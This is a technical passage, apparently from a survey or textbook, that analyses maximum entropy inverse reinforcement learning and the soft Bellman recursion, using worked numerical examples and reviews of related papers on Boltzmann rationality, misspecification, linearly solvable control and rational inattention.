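The difference between the models comes down to one term in the backward recursion. The 2008 algorithm, as Osa and colleagues set it out, averages the exponentials of the next states' values. Written in logarithms, its action value is

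Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ P(s'|s,a) exp(V(s'))

The soft Bellman recursion averages the values themselves, so its last term is Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'). The 2008 term is never smaller than this, and the two are equal only if all possible next states have the same value. For the gamble, the 2008 term is 2.31 and the soft Bellman term is 0. Rare outcomes can cause proportionally even larger errors.

| Prospect | Average value | Log of the average exponential |
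|---|---|---|
| 3 or −3 with equal chance | 0 | 2.31 |
| 10 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 5.40 |
| −100 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | −1.00 | −0.01 |
| −2 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | −0.020 | −0.009 |

The weighted model overvalues a jackpot and gives almost no weight to a disaster. When the possible values lie close together compared with σ, the excess is approximately their variance divided by 2σ. So the approximation is safe if chance makes little difference to what the agent can expect afterwards. It can fail even if actions nearly always have their intended result. The last row might describe a road with a 1% chance of a closure that reduces a driver's reward by 2 units, where the error would barely change the predicted route. The row above it might describe a road with a 1% chance of a serious crash. If an otherwise identical road without that risk is available,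 the soft-optimal driver takes the dangerous one 27% of the time, but the weighted model predicts almost 50%.

Lowering the temperature makes the error worse. In the original gamble, the agent's probability of gambling changes as follows.

| Temperature σ | Soft-optimal policy | Weighted trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 78.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 96.5% |

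As σ falls to zero, the soft-optimal policy always takes the safe action, which is optimal. The weighted model always gambles, because the gamble's best outcome is better than the safe payment. The weighted model is therefore least accurate for the most skilled demonstrators, whose behaviour is otherwise the easiest to explain.

In IRL, the error distorts the inferred reward. Suppose a large group of demonstrators follows the soft-optimal policy at σ = 1. They gamble 27% of the time, win half of their gambles and earn 0.73 on average. An observer uses the payoff as the only feature and looks for the weight at which the weighted trajectories have the same average payoff. The correct weight is 1, but at that weight the model's average payoff is 2.56. To match 0.73, the observer has to reduce the weight to 0.05, and would conclude that the demonstrators hardly care about money. The fitted model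 predicts that they gamble 49% of the time. Its log-loss is 0.684 per choice, compared with 0.582 for the soft-optimal policy.

The observer makes a different mistake when the unknown is the value of the safe action. If the observer knows how much the gamble pays and how strongly people respond to payoffs, the estimate of that value is 3.31 instead of 1, which is more than the gamble pays when it succeeds. Under the model, the gamble is almost certain to win, so the observer can explain why people turn it down only by assuming that they value the safe action highly.

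Ziebart and colleagues describe the 2008 approach to random environments as marginalising over future states, which means adding up the weights of the trajectories that begin with each action. The resulting policy is usable because real chance then determines the outcomes, but it is still the same policy that gambles 79% of the time. They object that the approach offers no softened version of optimal decision theory.

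### Conditioning on success

The same error can arise without demonstrations in control as inference, an approach that treats planning as statistical inference. Sergey Levine reviewed it in a 2018 tutorial. The modeller invents a success signal that appears at each step with probability exp(r(s,a)), after lowering all rewards so that this probability never exceeds 1. The modeller assumes that the agent chooses actions at random, then infers which actions it probably took, given that every step succeeded.

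If we subtract 3 from every payment in the gamble, a win always succeeds, the safe action succeeds with probability e^−2, and a loss with probability e^−6. We can then imagine 100,000 agents that choose at random.

| What happened | Agents | Agents that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 50,000 | 6,767 |
| Gamble and win | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Gamble and lose | 25,000 | 62 |

Of the 31,829 successful agents, 79% gambled, and 99.8% of those gamblers won. These percentages are the probabilities of the weighted trajectories, and the backward calculation again takes the logarithm of an average exponential. The result correctly describes what successful agents did, but it is bad advice for an agent that still has to choose, because conditioning on success selects lucky coin tosses along with good decisions.

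The variational correction keeps the chances as they are. Instead of using the conditioned distribution p directly, the modeller considers only distributions q that an agent could produce by following some policy π in the real environment. The modeller then picks the one with the smallest relative entropy to p, averaging over q. The transition probabilities appear in both q and p, so they cancel in the ratio, which leaves

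E_q[log(q/p)] = constant − E_q[R − Σ log π(a_t|s_t)]

The random starting policy adds only a constant if trajectories have a fixed length and every state offers the same number of actions. Minimizing the left-hand side therefore maximizes the expected reward plus the causal entropy. The solution is the soft-optimal policy, which gambles 27% of the time.

Holding the chances fixed is not enough, because relative entropy is not symmetric. If the modeller measures it the other way round, averaging over p, the best policy copies how often the successful agents took each action, and with a fair coin it gambles 79% of the time. Averaging over q takes into account the losses the policy would incur.

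### Discounting

Discounting breaks the exponential formula too, even in a deterministic environment. With γ below 1, the logarithms along a trajectory add up to

Σ log π(a_t|s_t) = R − V(s_0) − (1 − γ) Σ V(s_t)

where the sum on the right covers the states after the first. R is still the undiscounted total, although the agent discounts. The last term lowers the probability of trajectories that pass through valuable states, so the probability no longer depends on total reward alone, with or without discounting. Multiplying each logarithm by γ^t before adding them does give the discounted total minus V(s_0), but the result is then no longer the logarithm of a probability.

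In the example from the discussion of causal entropy, the agent can stop at once or continue to a choice between two actions. All three trajectories have a total reward of zero, so the exponential formula gives each a probability of 1/3. The soft-optimal policy gives the same probabilities when γ is 1. When γ is 0.9, the probability of stopping at once rises to 0.349 and that of each other trajectory falls to 0.326, because discounting reduces the value of having a choice later.

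The formula fails completely for the worker who chooses between staying in an old job and retraining. If γ is 0.9 and retraining is a final move worth 18, a worker who stays for k periods and then retrains has a discounted total of 10 + 8 × 0.9^k. The table shows how probable staying for k periods first is compared with retraining at once.

| Periods before retraining | Discounted total | Relative weight, exp(discounted total) | Relative probability, soft-optimal policy |
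|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 17.2 | 0.449 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 16.48 | 0.219 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 12.79 | 0.0055 | 0.0002 |

Under the soft-optimal policy, each further period in the old job multiplies the probability by 0.425. The exponential weights, however, never fall below a fixed positive value, because the discounted total never drops below 10. Since k can take infinitely many values, the weights add up to infinity and can't be rescaled into probabilities.

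Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues prove that their random-utility model matches the 2008 model when γ = 1. For other values of γ, they leave a trajectory's probability as a product over steps. They present maximum entropy IRL as the special case with Gumbel shocks and no discounting. Their proof also depends on deterministic moves, which they assume from the start, so a full statement of the special case should include all three conditions.

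### The formula in later work

Researchers have continued to use the exponential formula outside these conditions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a forthcoming textbook, correctly restricts the simple version to deterministic environments. For random environments, it multiplies the formula by the transition probabilities and recommends choosing reward weights by maximum likelihood. It does not warn that this makes the agent expect good luck, an assumption that reduced a weight of 1 to 0.05 in the gamble. It also discounts the features, so even its deterministic formula differs from the soft-optimal policy when γ is below 1.

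*Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Pignat and colleagues, 2020) uses both definitions. It studies whether a learner progresses faster when a teacher presents demonstrations from easy to hard. One of its rankings uses a demonstration's discounted reward, on the grounds that the demonstration's probability is proportional to the exponential of that reward. The other multiplies the soft-optimal action probabilities. The paper presents these as two interpretations of the same objective, in an MDP that allows random transitions. In the gamble, the two rankings disagree because a win has the highest reward but the safe action gives the most probable trajectory.

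The difference had little effect in their tests, which used three grid worlds and the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which each move has only one possible result. The table gives the learner's final error in matching the teacher's features, multiplied by 100.

| Environment | Random order | Ranked by reward | Ranked by action probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Grid 2 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
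| Grid 3 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Towers of Hanoi | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) train agents to reach many different goals, then infer a demonstrator's goal from a single trajectory. They define the demonstrator as an agent that maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions, which makes its policy soft-optimal. They then state that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and exp(R), without restricting this to deterministic environments. The formula does not hold in general when transitions are random, and the same paper uses an environment with a 50% transition as a counterexample to a rival method. The formula also omits the discounting used to train the agents.

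Taking the exponential formula literally would mean inferring intention from luck. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal chance, and reaching the intended room is worth 3. A demonstrator who wants A and one who wants B are equally likely to take this action, so the room they end up in is no evidence of which one they wanted. Under the formula, however, a demonstrator who arrives in room A is e^3, or about 20, times as likely to have wanted A as B.

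The method that Wantlin and colleagues use in practice can avoid this mistake. Their inference model learns from trajectories that the agent's own policies produce in the environment, where random outcomes occur at their true frequencies, so it doesn't need to evaluate the formula. They also use the formula to justify letting each state and action contribute separately to the inference about the goal. That simplification holds without the formula, because the transition probabilities are the same for every goal and the remaining factors are the action probabilities at each step.

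## Soft-optimal choice compared with softmax over ordinary action values

Researchers who call an agent "Boltzmann rational" compute the action values for its softmax policy in different ways. Some use soft values, while others solve the usual Bellman equation, with a maximum, and apply the softmax only at the end. The two policies agree when every action ends the problem, but they can differ widely when an action leads to further choices.

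### Planning as if the mistakes will stop

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use ordinary values. They start with a prior distribution over reward functions and update it with each recorded choice, which gives a range of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate. To do this they need the probability of each choice under each reward function, which they take to be proportional to

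exp(αQ(s,a))

Here Q is the ordinary action value and α is the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to pick good actions, so 1/α corresponds to σ. They assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time. They choose the exponential because it fits these assumptions and is easy to work with.

Turning the exponentials into probabilities requires dividing them by a sum that depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampling algorithm is fast treats this sum as a constant. An algorithm that left out the sum would favour high rewards everywhere, because adding the same amount to every reward would make the data look more probable without changing any choice.

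The Bayesian part of the method would work just as well with soft values. The choice model differs from a soft-optimal policy because it uses ordinary action values, which are calculated assuming optimal actions from the next step onwards. The agent can therefore make mistakes now but plans as if it will make none later, whereas a soft-optimal agent's values account for the randomness of its later choices.

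The smallest example is a two-stage choice like the earlier one between stopping and continuing. Left gives a reward of 1 and ends the problem. Right gives no reward but leads to a choice between two further actions, each with a reward of 1. With σ = 1 and no discounting, Left and Right both have an ordinary value of 1, so the softmax gives each a probability of 1/2. The soft value of Right is 1 + log 2, or 1.693, so the soft-optimal agent chooses Right with probability 2/3, as before. With ten later actions instead of two, that probability rises to 10/11, while the softmax over ordinary values still gives 1/2.

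Lowering the temperature does not remove this difference. With n equally good later actions, the bonus is σ log n, and the softmax divides it by σ again, so the probability of going right is n/(n + 1) at every temperature. The bonus can also outweigh a real difference in reward. If Left gives a reward of 2 and Right leads to ten actions that each give 1, the soft-optimal agent at σ = 1 goes right 79% of the time, compared with 27% for an agent that applies softmax to ordinary values.

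The soft-optimal answer seems more natural when we look at whole trajectories. The soft-optimal agent takes each of the three equally good routes with probability 1/3. Softmax over ordinary values gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so a route becomes less likely just because it shares its first step with another. For routes that overlap almost completely, though, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 is more reasonable. On Ziebart and Maas's taxi data, their model, which is soft-optimal when moves are deterministic, did slightly better than the model with ordinary values. Its predicted route overlapped with 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance on average, against 77.3%.

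### When more options are worth having

Whether the bonus makes sense depends on what the shocks represent. Suppose Right leads to a restaurant with ten dishes and Left to one with a single dish, all equally good on average. A diner who will know on the night what they feel like eating can expect to enjoy their choice of the ten more than the single dish. This option value is real, and softmax over ordinary values leaves it out.

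The bonus is an artefact if the agent has no private reasons for choosing among the later actions. Suppose there are two rooms that an agent can never leave once inside, one with two buttons and one with four, and no button does anything. If γ is 0.99 and the agent presses a button every period, the soft value of a room with n buttons is σ log n/(1 − γ). The room with four buttons is therefore worth about 69σ more, and a soft-optimal agent would give up a large reward to enter it. As with the worker's duplicate desk, the distortion grows with every period. A modeller can create it by accident, for example when deciding whether walking into a wall counts as an action in a grid world.

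The timing of decisions also distinguishes the two cases. Suppose someone will travel in ten months and can choose among ten equally good holidays either today or then. With γ = 0.9 per month and σ = 1, choosing today adds log 10, or 2.30, to the soft value, while choosing in ten months adds the discounted amount, 0.80. The soft-optimal agent therefore prefers to choose today, although waiting would let it learn more about where it wants to go. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, prove that the standard model always implies this preference for early decisions. They trace it to the assumption that shocks attach to actions, including those, such as booking or buying, that don't immediately affect consumption. If shocks attached to consumption instead, the agent would never prefer a smaller menu or an earlier choice. But a person who knew those shocks in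 advance would then book or buy with no visible randomness, and letting the information arrive gradually would usually rule out closed-form solutions.

### Agents who dislike long menus

Fudenberg and Strzalecki keep the softmax within each period but allow the agent to dislike large menus, where a menu is the list of actions available at one time. With n actions on the menu, its value becomes

V = σ log Σ exp(Q(a)/σ) − κσ log n

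The number κ measures choice aversion. When κ is 0, this is the usual soft value. When κ is 1, the penalty exactly cancels the bonus for equally good actions, so Left and Right tie again in the two-stage example. When κ is 2, the agent chooses Right 1/3 of the time.

They derive this formula from axioms about observable choice probabilities. Within a period, every action has positive probability and the odds between two actions do not depend on the rest of the menu, which gives the softmax. Preferences over today's outcomes do not depend on tomorrow's menu, and preferences over tomorrow's menus do not depend on today's outcome. The recursivity axiom connects the periods. If the agent would choose more often from one of two same-sized menus when picking from both combined tomorrow, it must prefer that menu today.

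Menus of different sizes need a separate axiom, replica invariance. It requires the odds of choosing one menu over another to stay the same when every item on both menus is replaced by the same number of equally good items. Doubling any menu must therefore change its value by a fixed amount, which is why the penalty is proportional to log n. The remaining axioms keep the discount factor, the utilities and κ constant over time and ensure that the agent prefers good outcomes sooner. If the set of possible outcomes is rich enough, choice probabilities satisfy all these axioms exactly when the model fits them for some κ ≥ 0.

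Applying the recursivity axiom to menus of any size gives the usual soft-optimal agent. Suppose one menu has two items, another has one, and all three items are equally good. An agent choosing among all three would pick from the two-item menu 2/3 of the time, so under the axiom it must prefer that menu. If the axiom instead compared the average probability per item, the value would be 1/3 for both menus and the agent would be indifferent, which corresponds to κ = 1.

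In general, the agent wants to add an action to a menu of n only if it would then choose that action with probability above

1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ

At κ = 0 the threshold is zero, so the agent welcomes any new action, however bad. At κ = 1 the agent welcomes a new action only if it is more likely to be chosen than the average action. Fudenberg and Strzalecki interpret that case as costly attention, because the entropy term becomes a penalty for departing from a uniformly random choice. They also apply the model to magazine subscriptions. A reader who would skip a quarter of the issues can either decide each time or subscribe and no longer have to decide. Leaving prices aside, the reader is more likely than not to subscribe if κ is above 0.415.

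The model still depends on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose κ and σ are 1 and a menu has one action worth 1 and another worth 0. The menu is worth 0.620. Listing the better action twice raises this to 0.763, and listing the worse one twice lowers it to 0.453. The value stays the same only if the modeller copies every action the same number of times.

An IRL observer would also struggle to detect choice aversion. The penalty depends only on the state the agent reaches, so a standard soft-optimal agent would behave identically if each reward r(s,a) were reduced by γκσ times the expected log of the number of actions on the next menu. With unrestricted rewards, the observer would fit the data perfectly and conclude that the agent dislikes the states that offer many actions. Fudenberg and Strzalecki can identify κ because they assume that an outcome has the same utility whichever menu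 it appears on. They knew of no evidence on how common each combination of preferences is, for larger or smaller menus and for earlier or later decisions.

### An agent who expects its own mistakes

A soft-optimal agent treats its later randomness as a benefit. Another agent might also choose by softmax and know that it will keep doing so, but regard every departure from the best action as a mistake. Its value for a set of actions is the softmax-weighted average of their values, Σ p(a)Q(a), which is log-sum-exp without the entropy bonus. Researchers call this average the Boltzmann operator. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use it in place of the maximum and call the result Boltzmann-rational. They cite a paper by Ziebart and colleagues for it, but that paper uses log-sum-exp.

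The table gives the probability of going right in the two-stage example, with σ = 1 and Left paying 1.

| Value of the later menu | Two actions that pay 1 | One that pays 1, one that pays 0 | Ten actions that pay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (ordinary) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Log-sum-exp (soft) | 0.667 | 0.578 | 0.909 |
| Log-sum-exp with κ = 1 | 0.500 | 0.406 | 0.500 |
| Softmax-weighted average | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.500 |

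The three agents differ most clearly in the middle column. A useless extra action attracts the soft-optimal agent, because a shock might make it the best choice. It makes no difference to an agent that expects to play perfectly, and it deters an agent that expects to pick it by mistake 27% of the time.

Asadi and Littman pointed out in 2017 that the weighted average can change by more than any of the action values do, because the weights change along with the values. At σ = 1, action values of 2 and 0 have a weighted average of 1.762. Changing them to 3 and −1 moves each by 1 but raises the average by 1.166, to 2.928. The maximum and log-sum-exp are non-expansions, meaning that if no action value changes by more than d, neither does the result. The proof that value iteration converges relies on this property, so its absence is a drawback of the weighted average.

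As a result, the recursion can have several solutions. Suppose that an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.2 or leave for a reward of 0, which ends the problem, with γ = 0.98 and σ = 1. In one solution, the state has a value of 0.32 and the agent stays 63% of the time. In another, the value is 9.98 and the agent almost never leaves. Both are self-consistent because an agent that expects to leave soon by mistake has little reason to stay now. Value iteration finds the low solution if it starts from 0 and the high one if it starts from 10. In IRL, a reward function may therefore not determine the behaviour it is used to explain. The soft recursion has a single solution here, 10.002.

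### Assuming one model when another is true

If rewards are unrestricted, both the soft-optimal model and softmax over ordinary action values can fit any policy that gives every action positive probability. An observer therefore cannot use goodness of fit to tell which model is right, even though the rewards inferred under the two models can be very different.

Suppose that Left gives a reward of 1 and Right leads to ten actions that each give 2. A person who applies softmax to ordinary action values goes right 73% of the time. An observer who knows Left's reward but assumes soft-optimal behaviour attributes Right's appeal to the number of later actions, and infers that each gives −0.30. A machine trained on the inferred rewards would go left and receive 1 instead of 2. The reverse error occurs when Left gives 2, the ten later actions each give 1, and the person is soft-optimal. An observer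 who assumes softmax over ordinary values then infers that each later action gives 3.30, and the machine goes right and receives 1 instead of 2.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify which wrong assumptions are harmless. They consider finite MDPs in which every state is reachable, and an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward that reproduces the observed policy exactly. They count a wrong assumption as harmless if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one. They use two standards of equivalence: the weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

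By the weaker standard, softmax over ordinary action values works when, and only when, the demonstrator gives every action positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often. The observer looks for a reward whose ordinary action values, passed through a softmax, match the recorded frequencies, so the most frequent actions are optimal under that reward. The method therefore recovers the right optimal policies from a demonstrator who makes a random mistake 10% of the time, however bad the mistake, even though Ramachandran and Amir exclude such an expert. It doesn't work reliably for soft-optimal demonstrators, who may take a worse action most of the time because it leads to more options.

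| Model the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Softmax over ordinary values | Any, if every action has positive probability and the optimal ones are most frequent | Wrong temperature only |
| Soft-optimal behaviour | Some, with no simple description | Wrong temperature only |

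Skalse and Abate place soft-optimal behaviour between the other two models in robustness, but this comparison covers only errors about how people choose. None of the three models is guaranteed to give the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. For example, suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.4 chooses between 1 now and 2 next period. The later payment has a discounted value of 0.8, so the person slightly favours the immediate one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the later payment is worth only 0.89, and a machine that plans with 0.9 and these inferred rewards takes the immediate payment. With the true rewards, it would wait. Skalse and Abate find this result surprising, since researchers often set the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

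Their theorems concern exact equivalence, so an error that breaks it may still have only a small effect. They expect a nearly correct discount factor to give similar optimal policies, but leave the analysis for later work. Prior knowledge can also help. For example, if the observer knows that only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

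Chan and colleagues used simulations, where the true reward is known, to measure how much a wrong model of a person's choices harms reward inference. Each simulated person followed the Bellman equation with one part altered. Some were short-sighted, some were too optimistic about chance events, and some overestimated or underestimated how much control they had. An observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour in small random MDPs and computed the exact probability of each of 64 candidate rewards. When the observer treated these people as Boltzmann-rational, it often gave the true reward a lower probability than it had before seeing any data.

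One of their examples is a short-sighted person in a grid world who walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes the person considered both rewards concludes that the nearby one must be almost as large as the other, or larger. Skalse and Abate's guarantee does not cover this person, because their most frequent action is not the optimal one.

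Overconfidence probably causes part of the damage. Chan and colleagues fixed the observer's inverse temperature at 10, so the observer treats serious mistakes as very unlikely. At an inverse temperature of zero, the observer would learn nothing from the data and do no worse than the prior, so estimating the temperature should limit the harm. Knowing roughly how the person is biased also helps. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who mistook a person who plans only a few steps ahead for one who discounts heavily.

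When the observer's model was correct, some biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones did. Someone who chooses between A and B by softmax reveals how much they prefer A by how often they choose it, whereas a rational person who prefers A always chooses it, however small the difference. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead made much the same manoeuvre under all four, and the observer's log-loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 from guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed, and the log-loss fell to 0.690.

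## Other derivations of the same recursion, and how the assumptions compare

The soft Bellman recursion also follows from assumptions other than Gumbel shocks and maximum causal entropy. Its log-sum-exp appears when an agent's objective penalizes departures from a habit or the use of information, and when the agent guards against adversarial changes to its rewards. It also appears when a learning algorithm takes the maximum of values that it has estimated with error. These explanations can fit the same choices but give different predictions about what people would do if a road closed or a habit broke.

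### A price for departing from a default

Suppose that an agent has a default policy μ(a|s), such as a habit, and pays σ times the relative entropy between the policy it uses and the default. In state s it chooses probabilities q to maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − σ Σ q(a) log(q(a)/μ(a|s))

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021) solves this kind of problem by turning the whole expression into a relative entropy. The two sums combine into

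−σ Σ q(a) log[q(a)/(μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/σ))]

The terms μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/σ) do not sum to 1. Let c be their sum, and let p(a) be each term divided by c. The expression is then

σ log c − σ Σ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a))

The remaining sum is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. So p is the best policy, and the value of the state is

V(s) = σ log Σ μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

This is log-sum-exp with the default probabilities as weights. The 2021 derivation assumes that each action leads to one known state, but the algebra also works for random transitions if Q averages over next states. The policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with the default as the prior. *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference* (2025) obtains the same form by adding a baseline policy to control as inference.

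With n actions and a uniform default, every weight is 1/n, so V is the usual log-sum-exp minus σ log n. If every state offers the same number of actions, all state values fall by σ log n/(1 − γ) and the policy stays the same. *Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) describes the objective with a uniform default as the standard entropy objective up to a constant. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes that relative-entropy problems become maximum entropy problems when the reference distributions are uniform.

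If the number of actions varies between states, the subtraction changes behaviour. The worker, for example, has two actions in the old job and no decisions to make in the new one. At σ = 1, a uniform default therefore subtracts log 2 from the worker's payoff for every period in the old job, and the share of workers who retrain each period rises from 57% to 77%. The worker is then Fudenberg and Strzalecki's choice-averse agent with κ = 1.

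A well-chosen default can also handle duplicate actions. If the commuter's default assigns probability 1/2 to the car and 1/4 to each of the red and blue buses, and all three are equally good, the commuter still takes the car half the time. But the modeller has to know that the buses are duplicates, and has to change the default when one of them is withdrawn.

An observer can easily mistake a default for a preference. Expanding the logarithm shows that an agent with reward r and default μ behaves exactly like a standard soft-optimal agent with reward r + σ log μ. Suppose workers' default, from habit, is to stay 90% of the time. At σ = 1, about 52% of them still retrain each period, because retraining is worth so much. An observer who assumes the standard model can fit their choices perfectly by adding a penalty of log 10, or 2.30, for retraining. If a reorganisation breaks the habit, this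 penalty disappears, even though the work and the pay are unchanged.

The weakest assumption is therefore that the observer knows the default and how it will respond to a change. The agent also never takes an action that has zero probability under the default, because the penalty would be infinite. Engineers who train a policy on recorded data can use this limit to keep the trained policy within the recorded actions, by choosing the policy that generated the data as the default.

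### When the agent controls the transitions

Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, attaches the same kind of cost to the next state instead of the action. Without control, the system moves from s to s' with probability p(s'|s), its passive dynamics. The agent can replace these probabilities with any u(s'|s) that is zero wherever p(s'|s) is zero, at a cost equal to the relative entropy of u and p. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that without this cost or some other restriction, the agent would move to the lowest-cost state every time.

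In terms of rewards, and without discounting, the solution is

V(s) = r(s) + log Σ p(s'|s) exp(V(s'))

Setting z(s) = exp(V(s)) turns this into

z(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s'|s) z(s')

which is linear in z. The optimal probability of moving to s' is proportional to p(s'|s) z(s').

Averaging the exponentials of future values is correct for Todorov's agent because it can influence chance events, but it was a mistake in the 2008 weighted-trajectory model. Given a fair coin flip with a reward of 3 or −3, his agent would accept a penalty of 0.68 to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 99.8%, for a net value of 2.31. If every action leads to a different state with certainty, choosing transitions is the same as choosing actions, and his model matches one that penalizes departures from a default policy. If transitions are random, the two models generally differ.

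Linearity makes planning fast. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), Todorov simulated a car that has to park on a hill, with its position and speed on a grid of 101 by 101 points. Policy iteration, a standard method, needed ten rounds, each requiring the solution of a system of linear equations, while the new model needed the equivalent of one. The advantage depends on having no discounting, because a discount factor γ turns z(s') into z(s')^γ and makes the equation nonlinear. Todorov found that repeated substitution still converged quickly with discounting.

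Todorov also approximates ordinary MDPs with problems of this type, choosing the passive dynamics and state costs so that reproducing any ordinary action's transition probabilities incurs the same cost as the action itself. In a grid world where each move succeeds 80% of the time, the values in the two problems were closely related (R² = 0.986). The agent in the constructed problem did somewhat better because it could also choose transition probabilities that no ordinary action offers.

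This freedom is hard to justify for a driver, who cannot make the lights turn green through extra effort. It is easier to accept for an animal's movements, where the passive dynamics can describe how the animal moves when it is not pursuing anything. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018) uses Todorov's model this way. The ratio of observed to passive transition probabilities then indicates how valuable each next state is relative to the others. In a car simulation, Todorov inferred values from 20 transitions per state, but could not infer them for states that no transition reached.

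### Paying for information

In Rust's model the agent knows something the observer does not. Models of rational inattention allow the reverse. The observer may know exactly how good each option was on a given day, while the agent would have had to spend effort to find out. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that an agent in this position can also make softmax choices.

Their agent makes a single choice. It knows how likely different lists of action values x are, and it can buy any signal about the actual list before acting. The price is σ times the mutual information, which measures how much the signal reduces the agent's uncertainty. Information that does not affect the choice is not worth buying, so the cost depends only on how closely the action follows the values:

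σ E[Σ π(a|x) log(π(a|x)/μ(a))]

where μ(a) is the average of π(a|x) over all lists x. This is the relative-entropy cost again, with the agent's own average behaviour as the default. For any given π, no other default would make the cost lower. The agent therefore acts as if it chose the best default along with the best policy, and the result is a softmax weighted by μ.

Suppose a commuter can drive or take the train. The train is always worth 1, while driving is worth 2 if the road is clear and 0 if it is jammed. Let σ be 1.

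| Days when the road is clear | Drives, on average | Drives when it is clear | Drives when it is jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 40% | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| 30% | 7% | 16% | 3% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A commuter with private payoff shocks would produce the top row's percentages, 73% and 27%, no matter how often the road was clear. The inattentive commuter checks less carefully as clear roads become rarer, and stops checking and always takes the train once the road is clear less than about 27% of the time. An observer with data from only the first situation could not tell the two commuters apart, but would predict very different responses to a new bottleneck depending on which one they assumed.

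Duplicate options cause no difficulty here. If the commuter knows that a red bus and a blue bus are always equally good, the two buses share the default weight of a single bus, so adding the second one does not take passengers from the car.

Rawat and Rust describe the 2015 model as one-shot and argue that a sequential version would have to include the agent's beliefs in the state, because what the agent learns today is still useful tomorrow. Jakub Steiner, Colin Stewart and Matějka solved a general class of sequential problems in 2017. Their solution resembles dynamic logit, the soft-optimal policy of econometrics, with a bias towards an optimal default rule. The default can depend on the agent's past actions but not on the current state, which the agent sees only if it pays attention. For any fixed default, the agent faces the weighted soft recursion. The optimal default equals the average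 frequency of each action after a given history.

They also found that the model fits choice data exactly as well as dynamic logit but predicts different responses to change. As with habits, this is because dynamic logit can absorb σ log μ into the payoffs but then holds those payoffs fixed in a new environment, where an inattentive agent would choose a new default.

The least plausible assumption is that the penalty for acquiring information is proportional to mutual information. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so it ignores how similar two situations are. If the probabilities are the same, telling a completely clear road from a nearly clear one carries the same penalty as telling a clear road from a blocked one. The observer also needs to know the agent's prior beliefs, and would usually have to assume that they match the actual frequencies.

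### Guarding against a hostile change

The minimax theorem of Ziebart and colleagues protects a forecaster from the worst possible demonstrator. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove results that protect the agent itself. They consider an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then replaces the reward r with another reward r̃. For a single choice with σ = 1, the adversary can pick any r̃ that satisfies

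log Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

The sum grows quickly if the adversary lowers any reward by a large amount, so ε acts as a budget. The relative-entropy identity gives the worst expected reward that a policy π can suffer:

Σ π(a) r(a) + H(π) − ε

(The paper's theorem omits −ε, which affects the size of the guarantee but not which policy is best.) Maximising the worst case is therefore the same as maximising expected reward plus entropy, which the softmax policy does.

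In one example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. A budget of log 2 is the smallest that lets the adversary choose these original rewards.

| Policy | Expected reward, original | Expected reward, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 2 | 1.31 |
| Softmax | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Equal odds | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The adversary hurts the softmax policy most by making both actions worth 1.62. It lowers the better action's reward by 0.38, and the budget then forces it to raise the other's by 0.62. The softmax policy gives up 0.27 in the original problem to gain 0.31 in the worst case. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely such an adversary is.

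In longer problems, the budget applies to the average total along the agent's path, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many. This average depends on which states the agent visits, so the set of possible rewards differs between policies, which makes their guarantees harder to compare.

The result for changed transition probabilities is weaker. It gives only a lower bound on worst-case performance, and only for positive rewards. To obtain the bound for a reward r in a problem with T steps, the agent has to be trained on a different, pessimistic reward:

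(1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s'|s,a)

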